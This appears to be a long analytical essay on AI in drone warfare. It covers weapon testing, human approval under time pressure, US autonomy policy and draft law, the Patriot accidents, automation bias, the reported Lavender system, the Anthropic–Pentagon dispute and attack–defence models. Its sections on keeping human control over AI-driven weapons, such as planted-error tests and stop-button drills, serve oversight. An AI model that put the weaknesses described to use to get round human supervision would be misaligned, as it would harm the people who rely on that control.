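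Developers can add boxes and somersaults to the training data, but the enemy will then try something else. Kim did a mild version of this when he found that he could let a faster drone lose through its own mistakes. The results from Geles and colleagues suggest that training against many different opponents helps software handle unexpected tactics, but all of those opponents were trying to win a race, not to make the drone mistake a bus for a tank. People often adapt to new tricks within hours, while a fixed program needs an update. However, that update can reach every drone at once, which may be faster than retraining thousands of pilots.

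### A test that would settle it

The most useful trial would take place during ordinary operations at the front. A drone brigade could fit every drone with a guidance module and switch on half of them at random. It would then compare hits per launch between the two halves on the same roads in the same weather, counting drones lost on the way as misses. A few hundred sorties would be enough to tell a doubling of the hit rate from a small improvement. Ukrainian units already record most of their strikes on video, so cost is probably a smaller obstacle than commanders, who may not want to switch off something that seems to work. But if modules are scarce, half the drones will fly without one anyway.

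That design suits terminal guidance, where a person has already picked the target. It would be wrong for weapons that choose their own targets, because people could die from the errors the trial was meant to count. Those weapons need a test range with unarmed drones, real vehicles of many kinds, a realistic share of civilian traffic and bad weather. An independent team should play the enemy, with its own budget for decoys and several weeks to study the drone between rounds. Skilled pilots should fly the same missions, so that testers can tell whether a poor score came from weak software or a very hard task.

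Detecting rare errors takes many trials. If a weapon attacks the wrong target in 1% of missions, it has about a one-in-three chance of completing 100 missions without a mistake. Testers would need roughly 300 missions without an error to be 95% confident that the true error rate was below 1%. They would need to repeat much of this testing after a major software update or a new enemy tactic. Ukraine's two-week approvals of new drones leave little time for testing on this scale.

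## Do human orders still govern a weapon that acts faster than people?

Suppose a radar on the edge of a town picks up a hundred attack drones five kilometres away. They are flying at about 600 kilometres an hour, so they will arrive in 30 seconds. The air defence crew's rules require a person to approve every shot. If that person needs ten seconds to look at a track, rule out a friendly aircraft and press a button, they can approve at most three shots, the third just as the drones arrive.

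More operators would help a little, but the crew would need 34 to approve a hundred shots in time, and they would have to avoid picking the same drones. Earlier warning would help much more. If the radar detected the drones 50 kilometres away, the crew would have five minutes, and four operators could handle the whole attack. Slower drones, such as the propeller-driven Shahed, would also be easier to handle. A Shahed flies at roughly a third of the speed, which gives one operator time for about nine approvals from five kilometres away.

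### Limits set before the attack

An officer could instead give the order in advance. The order might allow the guns, for the next ten minutes, to shoot at anything that enters a particular sector below 1,000 metres, flies faster than 400 kilometres an hour and doesn't answer the signal used to identify friendly aircraft. The software can then start engaging all hundred drones at once.

This saves the whole 30 seconds, but nobody checks each target any more, so nobody will notice a case that the officer didn't foresee when giving the order. For example, a friendly jet coming home low and fast with a broken transponder fits the description. If one friendly aircraft crosses the sector every hour, a ten-minute order has roughly a one-in-six chance of covering a crossing. A ten-hour overnight order covers about ten crossings, so the officer has accepted sixty times the risk. Someone watching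 a screen could still stop the guns, but that would also leave the real drones unopposed by them.

Horowitz (2025) argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published by War on the Rocks, that the judgement that matters comes when somebody authorises force, before the weapon is deployed, and that people have long controlled weapons this way. He would drop the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" because they imply a constant human oversight that even conventional weapons lack.

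He is right about artillery shells and homing missiles, which nobody supervises in flight. But a shell lands about a minute after someone decides to fire it, while a weapon that searches a road for an hour may attack based on a judgement made an hour earlier.

The argument from speed is also much stronger for defence than for attack. The crew in the example cannot slow the drones down, but a brigade hunting a lorry can usually wait ten seconds. When uncrewed fighters fired at digital targets in 2026, a person gave the order. In attack, jamming or the number of targets limits human judgement more often than speed does. American forces said they struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran operation, an average of one every 86 seconds. A single team would have had to rush, but ten teams sharing the work would have had more than 14 minutes for each target.

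Attackers and defenders can still push each other towards less supervision. Paul Scharre expects large swarms to overwhelm human defenders, who will respond by making their own systems more autonomous. He wrote for CNAS in March 2026 that people will eventually be unable to supervise everything the software does and will have to trust it.

### What American policy requires

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense policy usually called Directive 3000.09, requires designers to leave the people in charge of a weapon room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The United States does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, although people often say it does. Michael Horowitz, who headed the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office when the department revised the directive, told reporters that it didn't prohibit any particular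 weapon, according to Breaking Defense. The directive also doesn't define "appropriate", so an order given in advance could qualify.

The requirements are mostly about preparation. Testers must test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for input. Its controls must make clear which actions the operator performs, which the machine performs, and how to switch functions off.

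Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts several kinds, including supervised weapons that defend occupied bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target objects rather than people. If the crew in the example were guarding a base, its guns would probably not need this approval.

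It is hard to tell how much this review restrains anyone. The deputy defence secretary can waive most of it for urgent military need, and a spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Perhaps no weapon had met the conditions for review, or those that did had received waivers. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive.

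President Trump ordered another revision on 5 June 2026 in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and required annual reviews after that. The memorandum calls for faster adoption, but also for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", so the revision won't necessarily loosen the rules. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text appears to be the latest public one.

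Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* argued that the directive needed updating but not a broad rewrite. In a letter to Hegseth dated 12 June, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona and former Marine, asked whether 90 days was long enough to assess how a change might affect American troops.

American forces depend on bases in other countries, and a host government might close one if an American weapon killed local civilians. Gallego was concerned that an enemy could cause such deaths deliberately by finding a way to fool a hastily fielded weapon. This would be difficult to arrange, but the risk gives even a commander who thinks only about winning a reason to want slow, careful testing.

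### A minimum in law

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence authorisation act would write the existing review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A defence secretary could then no longer drop the process by issuing a new directive. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, step in and end an attack. The weapon would need a manual fallback and would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft would bar AI from making the decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

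The committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology and kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The officer's ten-minute order would probably comply, since the crew could halt the guns. A drone cut off from its operator by jamming would fit less easily, because nobody could supervise or stop it. If Congress passes the text, such a drone's compliance may depend on whether the Pentagon interprets the duty to allow intervention as covering the whole flight or only the part with a working radio link.

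The committee approved its draft by 18 votes to 9, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*, but the full Senate has not passed it. A motion to begin debate failed on 14 July, with 50 votes for and 46 against. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* attributes this to Democratic concerns about Iran and the size of the budget. The weapons rules came largely from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons.

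The House version, passed on 22 July, also has a programme for reporting AI incidents, so that part may be the most likely to survive. The two chambers had not agreed on a final act by 5 December. If they never do, the rules will probably come back, because Democrats won both chambers in November and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee from January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

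Some campaigners want a more exact rule. In a 2026 paper, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asks Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and it would not apply to defences that must act without delay.

ARI argues that trained software fails in unfamiliar places, so people need time to think if they are to catch its errors. Project Maven's image recognition, trained largely on footage of Afghanistan, was of little use in Ukraine until its developers added satellite images of that country. ARI bases the five seconds partly on a laboratory study of car drivers. It says people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and gain little more after seven.

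Laboratory studies of drivers are only a rough guide to how officers would act in a war. ARI also says that when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, as with Patriot in 2003, the operator cannot really override the machine. This weakens its case for a five-second minimum, which would also be too short. The minimum also exempts urgent defence, which accounts for most of the cases in which speed is the problem.

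A five-second delay would matter little in many attacks, though, since a lorry travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves only about 70 metres in that time. The more useful effect may be a written record, because a commander who wanted to leave people out would have to ask for a waiver. In a war with heavy jamming, waivers might become routine.

ARI's other proposal seems more valuable for weapons that fight within limits set in advance. Before the Pentagon signed a contract, the maker would have to supply a document listing the training data, the known failures and the uses the system is unsuitable for. An officer deciding how long an order should last needs that information more than an extra five seconds.

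Britain may be moving the other way. In June 2026 its defence officials were considering whether to lift a requirement that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. One official said that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". That is probably true of some adversaries, but it doesn't show which British weapons would work better without one. An exception for shooting down drones would be easy to justify, but one for attacking people would need a different argument, because those attacks seldom have to happen within 30 seconds.

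### Patriot in 2003

The two Patriot accidents in Iraq show how human supervision fails. In March 2003 an American battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an incoming anti-radar missile, and the operator, who had less than ten seconds to decide, trusted the classification.

The army then tried to give its crews more control by telling them to keep their launchers on standby, so that nobody could fire without first taking a deliberate step. In early April another crew saw what looked like a ballistic missile on its screen. The tactical director, the officer in charge, ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare. But the system was set so that ready launchers would fire automatically, and it shot down an American F/A-18, killing the pilot. According to ARI, the tactical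 director either didn't know about this setting or forgot it under pressure.

Lack of time explains the first accident better than the second. In the second, the army had added the kind of human step that people ask for, but the person who took it misunderstood what it did. A five-second delay might have let somebody notice the error, but clearer controls and better training would have addressed the problem more directly. The rule in Directive 3000.09 about showing which actions the machine performs covers this mistake almost exactly.

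John Hawley, a psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army, counted eleven engagements by American Patriot units in that campaign, nine against Iraqi missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Eleven engagements are too few to give a reliable error rate, and the software was an older kind that follows written rules.

### Trusting the machine's advice

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's advice when they should question it. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn measured it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some received advice from a human analyst and some from an AI system, and the researchers looked at how often people changed their answers.

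People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust the machine, while those who knew a little relied on it too much. Over-reliance then levelled off among those who knew most. If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course might make them worse supervisors than no course at all. But the survey participants were members of the public, with no lives at stake. ARI cites other research in which time pressure made the bias stronger, so the survey may understate the bias in combat.

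The most disputed wartime case is Lavender, the Israeli system that scores people for possible attack. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the army relied heavily on Lavender in the first weeks of the war in Gaza, and that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each person, mostly to check that the target was a man. The magazine's sources said the army knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time.

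The army rejected this account, saying that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether somebody was one, that the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that its analysts had to examine every target independently. The officers were anonymous, and outsiders cannot check their figures. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an army can require analysts to examine each target independently while officers under pressure spend 20 seconds on it.

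If the figures are right, haste was largely a choice, because the machine's speed did not require people to review names as quickly as it produced them. At 20 seconds each, one person could review 37,000 names in 26 eight-hour days. In the same time, about 30 people could have spent ten minutes on each name. Ten minutes might still be too little to decide whether somebody should die, but it would be enough to look at some of the evidence.

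Lavender also shows why having a person in the loop is a poor measure of control. Officers approved every strike, but by their own account they hardly decided anything. An officer who authorises a gun to fire at incoming drones for ten minutes approves no individual shot, yet may understand much better than they did what the order will do.

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. Officials from three projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials from four said their projects' requirements didn't align with the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI.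 The office that teaches those guidelines had filled three of its ten positions.

Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage, when an official might reasonably not know. But if people are supposed to exercise judgement before deployment, somebody should already be planning during early design how to notice mistakes.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon and one of its suppliers, Anthropic, fought publicly over who should set the limits on military use of AI. American forces reportedly used Anthropic's language model, Claude, through the Maven system in the war with Iran. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

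The Pentagon thought it needed the best models, without a company's restrictions, to stay ahead of rivals. It was also concerned about command, because the armed forces answer to an elected president and not to an unelected company like Anthropic. An officer who relied on Claude during an operation would not want its supplier to be able to object halfway through.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned about weapons that would choose whom to kill on their own. The company also argued that current models were not reliable enough to do this. Asking Anthropic to rely on the word "lawful" offered little reassurance, because American policy already permits autonomous weapons and the president could order the Pentagon to rewrite that policy in 90 days, which he soon did.

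The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a risk to the defence supply chain, and the company sued the administration on 9 March. The White House has since made the Pentagon's position general policy. The June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system that American forces depend on. Agencies must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, but they can grant exceptions of up to a year. By May the Pentagon had cleared eight AI companies for its most secret networks, so one supplier's refusal now matters less.

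The two sides may also have meant different things by the same terms. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) connects the dispute with the lack of an agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. A language model that drafts a target list for an officer isn't an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, but it could leave the officer with as little real choice as Lavender reportedly did.

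Both sides had a point. A government shouldn't need a company's permission for each operation, and a company shouldn't have to sell a product for a use in which it expects the product to fail. The company's point is weaker for narrow AI, because a maker can test interceptor software thousands of times on one task, whereas nobody can test a general-purpose model on everything an army might use it for.

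### A weapon that never refuses

A weapon can be dangerous even when it does exactly what its commander wants. Soldiers have a legal duty to refuse orders that are plainly criminal, such as an order to shoot prisoners, and some have done so. During the My Lai massacre in Vietnam in 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between American soldiers and villagers and told his crew to fire on the soldiers if they attacked. In Moscow in August 1991, members of a Soviet special forces unit declined to storm the Russian parliament during an attempted coup, which then collapsed.

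A drone with a stored profile has no such duty and no way to understand it. Suppose that each person asked to take part in a massacre has a 5% chance of refusing, independently of the others. If the attack needs a hundred pilots, the chance that at least one will refuse is more than 99%. If it needs only two people to launch a hundred autonomous drones, the chance is about 10%. One refusal out of a hundred might not stop the attack, but it could warn the victims or encourage other people to refuse.

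Most soldiers, however, obey. Many of Thompson's fellow soldiers took part in the killing at My Lai, and soldiers influence each other, so whether one refuses depends partly on what the others do. Soldiers also commit crimes that nobody ordered, which an obedient machine would not do. Perfect obedience could therefore save civilians if an army has lawful commanders and badly disciplined troops, but it would lead to more civilian deaths if the commanders are the criminals. The same weapon can pass from one government to the next, so it would be unwise to judge it only by the people in charge when the army buys it.

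Designers could build some refusals into a weapon. A drone could carry a map of hospitals, for example, and be programmed not to attack anything near them. This would prevent many mistakes, but a government that wanted to bomb a hospital could delete the map. The refusal would be harder to remove if the manufacturer controlled it, which is close to what Anthropic wanted and what the June memorandum forbids. But the manufacturer could be wrong, or could refuse a lawful order when it was most urgent.

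It may be more practical to keep enough people around the weapon who can refuse. An attack could require approval from two officers in separate chains of command, a technician to load the target profile, and a lawyer to sign the order. That is feasible for a planned strike on a town. Air defence crews have no time for these steps, but they also need them much less, because a gun that shoots only at drones is not much use for a massacre. The loss of people who can refuse is therefore another reason to treat weapons that attack people more strictly than interceptors.

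### How to tell whether control is real

An army could start to check whether its officers make the decisions themselves by counting how often they reject the software's recommendations. A low count doesn't prove that they approve everything automatically, because accurate software gives them little to reject. But if 10 of every 100 recommendations are wrong and officers reject only two, they are approving at least eight wrong ones.

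Planting known mistakes would be a better test. Airport security services do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage to see whether screeners notice. An army could mix false recommendations into an officer's queue, with a safeguard to keep them from reaching a weapon. If officers catch nine out of ten in quiet periods and two out of ten on a busy night, their commander will know how many recommendations they can handle. The test should reproduce the tiredness, noise and pressure of real operations as far as possible.

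Testing a stop button requires a different exercise. During a simulated swarm attack, testers could send a friendly aircraft through the defended sector without telling the crew, and record whether anyone stopped the guns in time. They would have to repeat this with many crews, because one attentive operator's success is weak evidence that others would succeed.

An officer who sets a weapon's limits in advance should first predict what it will do. Testers could show the officer a stretch of road and a traffic pattern, ask which vehicles the weapon would attack, and then run it unarmed. An officer who often guesses wrong does not control the weapon in any useful sense, even if it never leaves its permitted area. Passing this test would be decent evidence for Horowitz's view that judgement before deployment is enough.

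After real attacks, investigators would need the order, a record of how long each person spent on it, and the weapon's records of what it detected and why it fired. The Senate committee's draft would require some of these records. Armies will keep much of this secret for good reasons, but they could let an outside inspector see it and publish the totals, including how many planted errors officers missed.

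## How the numbers favour attack or defence

An air defence crew with accurate software and sensible orders may still fail to protect a town, because the result also depends on how many drones attack, how many the crew can stop, and what each side pays for its weapons.

### Leakage

If N weapons attack and the defence stops a share p of them, the number that get through is

N(1 − p)

Suppose 2,730 drones attack, a number based on Ukrainian wartime figures. If defences intercept 55% of them, about 1,228 get through. At 80%, 546 get through, and at 95%, about 137 do.

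Each percentage point added to the interception rate stops about 27 more drones, whatever the starting rate. But the last few points make the biggest proportional difference to the number that get through. Going from 55% to 60% cuts that number by a ninth, while going from 90% to 95% halves it. Those last points are also the hardest for an attacker to offset. If the rate rises from 55% to 80%, the attacker needs 2.25 times as many drones to get the same number through, or about 6,140 instead of 2,730. A rise from 80% to 95% multiplies the number needed by four, and a rise from 95% to 99% multiplies it by five.

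Even a small drop in a high interception rate can help the attacker a lot. If a new way of dodging interceptors lowers the rate from 95% to 90%, twice as many drones get through, just as if the attacker had launched twice as many. A software update that does this may be much cheaper than another 2,730 drones.

For some targets, such as an ammunition depot, even one hit may be too many. A defence with an independent 80% chance of stopping each of ten attackers has only an 11% chance of stopping them all. Allen (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense*, found a similar gap in simulations at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where 10 to 16 defending drones faced 8 to 12 attackers that swerved on the way in. When each defender chased the nearest attacker, the defenders stopped 80.2% of attackers on average, but stopped all of them in only 14.6% of the simulated attacks.

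Much of the trouble was that several defenders would chase the same drone while other attackers flew past. A planner that spread the defenders across all the attackers raised the chance of complete success to 94.6%, without adding drones or making them faster. A more elaborate program, which assumed that the attackers would manoeuvre against it, raised the figure to 96.8%, so most of the improvement came from fairly simple coordination. Real defenders would probably do worse, because Allen gave the defenders a perfect view of every drone, unlimited communications and higher speed, and the attackers could not see or react to them.

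### Layers that fail together

A country can put a second line of defence behind the first. If the two lines stop shares p₁ and p₂ of whatever reaches them, the leakage is

N(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Two layers that each stop 80% of the drones reaching them let through 4%, or about 109 of the 2,730. That is better than a single layer that stops 95%. A third layer like these would cut the number to about 22.

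This assumes that the second layer does as well against the drones that beat the first layer as against any others. It often won't, because both layers may share a weakness. Suppose both rely on cameras. On four nights out of five the air is clear and each layer stops 95% of the drones it faces, but on the fifth there is fog and each stops 20%. Each layer still averages 80%, but 0.25% of drones get past both layers on a clear night and 64% do in fog. About 13% get through overall if the attacks are spread evenly over the nights, or 355 drones instead of 109, and more will get through if the attacker waits for fog.

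Layers of defence can also rely on the same radar picture. *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty*, a 2026 simulation study, tested a program that assigned interceptors. With exact information, the program stopped 99.9% of attackers over 5,000 runs, but more got through when detection was uncertain. A second set of interceptors using the same radar picture would not help against a drone missing from it. Running the same image-recognition software in every layer creates a similar risk. Guns, jammers, nets and interceptor drones are less likely to all fail for the same reason.

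Layered defences sometimes do better than the formula predicts. If the first layer thins out a large attack, the crews behind it face fewer targets at once.

### What each kill costs

If an interceptor costs c and hits with probability q, the crew needs 1/q interceptors on average to destroy one target, so each kill costs c/q. A $4,000 interceptor that hits half the time costs $8,000 per kill. Against a $40,000 attack drone, the cost-exchange ratio is 0.2, which strongly favours the defender. Raising the hit rate to 80% lowers the cost per kill to $5,000 and the ratio to 0.125.

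Now suppose the crew uses a $1 million missile that hits 90% of the time. Each kill costs about $1.1 million, roughly 28 times the price of the $40,000 drone. Even a missile that never missed would cost 25 times as much as its target. Better guidance therefore barely reduces the cost per kill for such a missile, but it can reduce it a lot for a cheap interceptor that often misses. The attacker can also switch to cheaper drones. If a drone costs $500, a defender who spends $5,000 per kill is still spending ten times the drone's price.

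Speed also saves money by reducing the number of interceptors used. If each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting, a crew with time to fire one and then fire a second only if the first misses has a 75% chance of destroying the target and uses 1.5 interceptors on average. A crew that has to launch both at once has the same chance but always uses two.

Recognising what not to shoot at also affects the cost of each kill. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) describes simulations in which language models assigned defending drones to approaching aircraft. In one example, a cheaper model sent a defender after an aircraft that a stronger model recognised as a civilian camera drone and left alone. If half the objects a crew shoots down are harmless, each real kill costs twice as much. Attackers can cause this deliberately by mixing in cheap decoys.

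The c/q formula leaves out the cost of radars and crews, which may be high even on nights without attacks, and the value of what the drone would have destroyed. Spending $1.1 million to stop a $40,000 drone is sensible if it saves a $20 million transformer. But a defender who does this every night may run out of money or missiles before the attacker runs out of drones, unless the defender is much richer.

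### Lanchester's square law

These formulas treat attackers as targets that don't shoot back. In 1914 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester studied battles in which both sides shoot, work he included in his book *Aircraft in Warfare*. In a line of swordsmen, each fighter faces roughly one opponent, so extra men have to wait. With guns, everyone in a larger force can fire at a smaller one at the same time.

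Let b be the number of Blue aircraft and r the number of Red aircraft. Let u be the number of Blue aircraft that one Red aircraft destroys per minute, and v the number of Red aircraft that one Blue aircraft destroys per minute. At time t, the two forces shrink at these rates:

db/dt = −ur

dr/dt = −vb

It follows that vb² − ur² stays the same throughout the fight. Blue wins if vb² is larger than ur², so a force's strength is the quality of each aircraft multiplied by the square of the number of aircraft.

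For example, suppose Blue has 1,000 aircraft and Red has 1,000 equally good ones, but Red sends them in two groups of 500. Blue destroys the first group and has √(1,000² − 500²), or 866, aircraft left. It then destroys the second group and has 707 left, so it has lost 293 aircraft to Red's 1,000.

Under Lanchester's square law, a force with half as many aircraft as its opponent needs each one to be four times as effective to match it. AI software that doubles each aircraft's effectiveness therefore makes up for a numerical disadvantage of only about 1.4 to one.

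But the square law often doesn't apply. Lanchester pointed out that if both sides fire into an area instead of at individual targets, strength rises only in proportion to numbers, so concentration loses its special advantage. The law also fits drone defence poorly, because a Shahed on its way to a power station doesn't shoot at interceptors, and an interceptor that rams one drone cannot ram another. Even for crewed aircraft, Horwood, MacKay and Price found that data from several air campaigns did not fit the square law. Attack and defence followed different patterns, so one formula could not describe both.

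Recent simulations of armed swarms also give reasons for caution. In *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026) simulated two armed swarms, one flying at a valuable target and the other trying to stop it. They found sharp thresholds between success and failure, and formulas for trading numbers against weapon range or rate of fire that would have been hard to guess beforehand. They stress that these results describe their model, which still needs testing against real hardware. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) compared three ways of calculating losses when up to 70 defenders faced 50 attackers. The number of defenders needed depended on the method and on modest differences in the weapons, so a planner who relied on one such model could easily buy too few.

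### Hughes's salvo equation

Missiles arrive in bursts, and ships can shoot them down, so Lanchester's steady exchange of gunfire fits them badly. Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School, devised a different model. Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, calculated fleet B's losses from one salvo as

ΔB = (αA − b₃B) / b₁

Here A and B are the numbers of ships in the two fleets, and α is the number of accurately aimed missiles that each A ship fires. Each B ship can shoot down b₃ missiles, and it takes b₁ hits to put one B ship out of action. ΔB is the number of B ships that the salvo puts out of action. If ΔB comes out negative, B loses no ships. Fleet A's losses follow the same formula with the roles reversed.

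Suppose fleet A has six ships that fire four missiles each, and fleet B has five ships that can each shoot down four. B stops 20 of the 24 missiles, and four hit. If two hits disable a ship, B loses two ships. With one more ship, A would fire 28 missiles, eight would hit, and B would lose four of its five ships. But if each B ship could shoot down one more missile, the original attack would do no damage.

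In the leakage formula, the defence stops a fixed share of the attack, whereas in Hughes's salvo equation it stops a fixed number of missiles. Doubling the attack therefore doubles the damage under the leakage formula, but in the salvo equation example, doubling A's salvo from 24 missiles to 48 raises the number of hits sevenfold, from four to 28. A town's air defence probably follows the leakage formula until its crews run short of time or ammunition, and something closer to the salvo equation after that. It is therefore risky to judge a defence by its interception rate against small attacks.

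Hughes concluded that having more ships was the most consistently useful advantage. If A has twice as many ships as B, each of B's ships must fire twice as many missiles, shoot down twice as many and survive twice as many hits to match A. CIMSEC's *Distributed Maritime Operations* counts jamming and decoys as defensive power alongside interceptors, and these may keep working after a ship has fired its last missile.

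### What better AI changes

Better AI can raise an interceptor's hit rate, let a crew deal with more targets before they arrive, and stop two interceptors from chasing the same drone. It can also help attack drones dodge, navigate without satellites, and arrive together.

Software does much less to increase the number of weapons available. Suppose the defender has 2,000 interceptors against the 2,730 drones. If half of them hit, they destroy 1,000 drones and 1,730 get through. Raising the hit rate to 80% cuts the number that get through to 1,130. Doubling the stock to 4,000 at the original 50% hit rate cuts it to 730, provided the crews have time to fire them all. Software may help a factory run more smoothly, but it can't supply missing batteries, explosives or motors.

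The curve of the earth also limits warning time. Over flat ground, a radar on a ten-metre mast cannot detect a drone flying at 50 metres until it is about 40 kilometres away. A Shahed covers that distance in about 12 minutes. Faster software helps the crew use those minutes better, but they need a higher radar or sensors further forward to get more warning.

### When both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that the offence-defence balance can change as both sides spend more, even if they keep spending in the same proportion. In their models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, increased spending by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

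In a simple example, a border has ten mountain passes. No more than 1,000 soldiers from each side can usefully fight in any one pass, and attackers need more than twice the defenders' numbers to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly.

If each side has 1,000 soldiers, there are 100 defenders in each pass. The attacker sends everyone through one pass, loses 200 and gets 800 through. With 2,000 soldiers each, the attacker fills two passes and gets 1,200 through. With 4,000 each, there are 400 defenders in every pass and only 800 attackers get through, and with 5,000 each, none do. The two sides are equal in size every time, but once both are large enough, the defender can hold every pass.

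Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern:

- A fully defended point is nearly always safe.
- With enough spending, the defender can fully defend every point.
- At some lower level of spending, the attacker can find a point with too little protection.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, and achieves something if it succeeds anywhere.

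The same reasoning applies to software with a limited number of security flaws, since a defender who finds and fixes them all leaves the attacker nothing to use. But Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, point out that this helps only if defenders invest in security, and many companies spend little on it. A government that leaves its substations unprotected would have the same problem with drones.

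For missiles, the second condition probably fails. If the defender shares D interceptors equally among N missiles, and each interceptor has a probability q of hitting its target, the expected number of hits on the defender is

hN(1 − q)^(D/N)

where h is the probability that a missile hits if nothing stops it. Suppose h is 1 and q is 0.5. With 100 missiles and 200 interceptors, 25 missiles hit. With 1,000 missiles and 2,000 interceptors, 250 hit, although the ratio is the same. To keep the number at 25, the defender would need about 5,400 interceptors, or 27 times as many against ten times the attack. A single warship could not carry them, and interceptors fired in such numbers might get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect growth in missile numbers to keep favouring the attacker.

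They were less sure about drones. Defending drones might be able to hover around a target, coordinate their movements and destroy several attackers one after another, which would make it easier to fill the sky around the target with defenders. They called an eventual advantage for defence "plausible but far from certain". An interceptor that destroys itself on impact cannot destroy one attacker after another, though, and small drones can hover only until their batteries run out. Protecting one air base this way also looks much more feasible than protecting every power station in a country, particularly as the attacker can switch to the least protected targets.

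The model is also less informative about long wars because it covers only a single round of fighting. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that more rounds would not usually change the pattern, but they had not studied this in depth. A defender with full coverage one day may have almost none the next if it uses up its interceptors.

### When both sides use the same methods

If both sides get equally good AI, the improvements cancel out in Lanchester's model but not in the salvo example. In Lanchester's model, if u and v both double, the same side wins with the same losses in half the time. In the salvo example, if A's ships fire twice as many accurate missiles and B's ships shoot down twice as many, B stops 40 of 48 missiles. Eight hit instead of four, and B loses four ships instead of two. If B could stop the whole salvo before the improvements, it still could afterwards.

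Attackers and defenders also have different tasks, so the same method may help one more than the other. A drone attacking a power station has to reach a fixed target, while an interceptor has to hit a moving one that may swerve. But the defender can put sensors and crews along the drone's route. We can't tell from any of these models which side would gain more from the next improvement in image recognition or guidance.

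These models are more useful for deciding what to measure and for finding where a defence might suddenly fail. Hughes describes a 1990 thesis by T. R. Beall, who found that simple equations could reproduce the main features of past naval battles if the analyst knew which ships had fired, when, at what, and how often they had hit. Without those facts, even a detailed model could not reproduce them. An air defence planner has the same difficulty with the hit rate, q, because this month's value may not hold after the attacker's next software update.

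## Have defences kept pace in practice?

Ukraine provides the best evidence, because Russia attacks it with large numbers of drones and Ukrainian officials regularly publish how many their forces stop. In early 2026 Ukraine became very good at stopping propeller-driven drones. Russia then switched to faster, jet-powered ones, and nearly half of those got through in September. By December Ukraine was stopping about four in five.

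Officials in Kyiv have reason both to exaggerate their success, which is good for morale, and to understate it, because they want more missiles from their allies. Their figures also cover different periods and types of drone, so small differences between them mean little.

### Interception rates in 2026

Kossov (2026), in *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*, reports that Ukraine's interception rate fell during 2025 but rose from 80.2% in December to 90% in March. The share of drones getting through halved, even though Russia was launching record numbers. Ukraine's defence ministry credited new air defence systems and improvements to existing ones.

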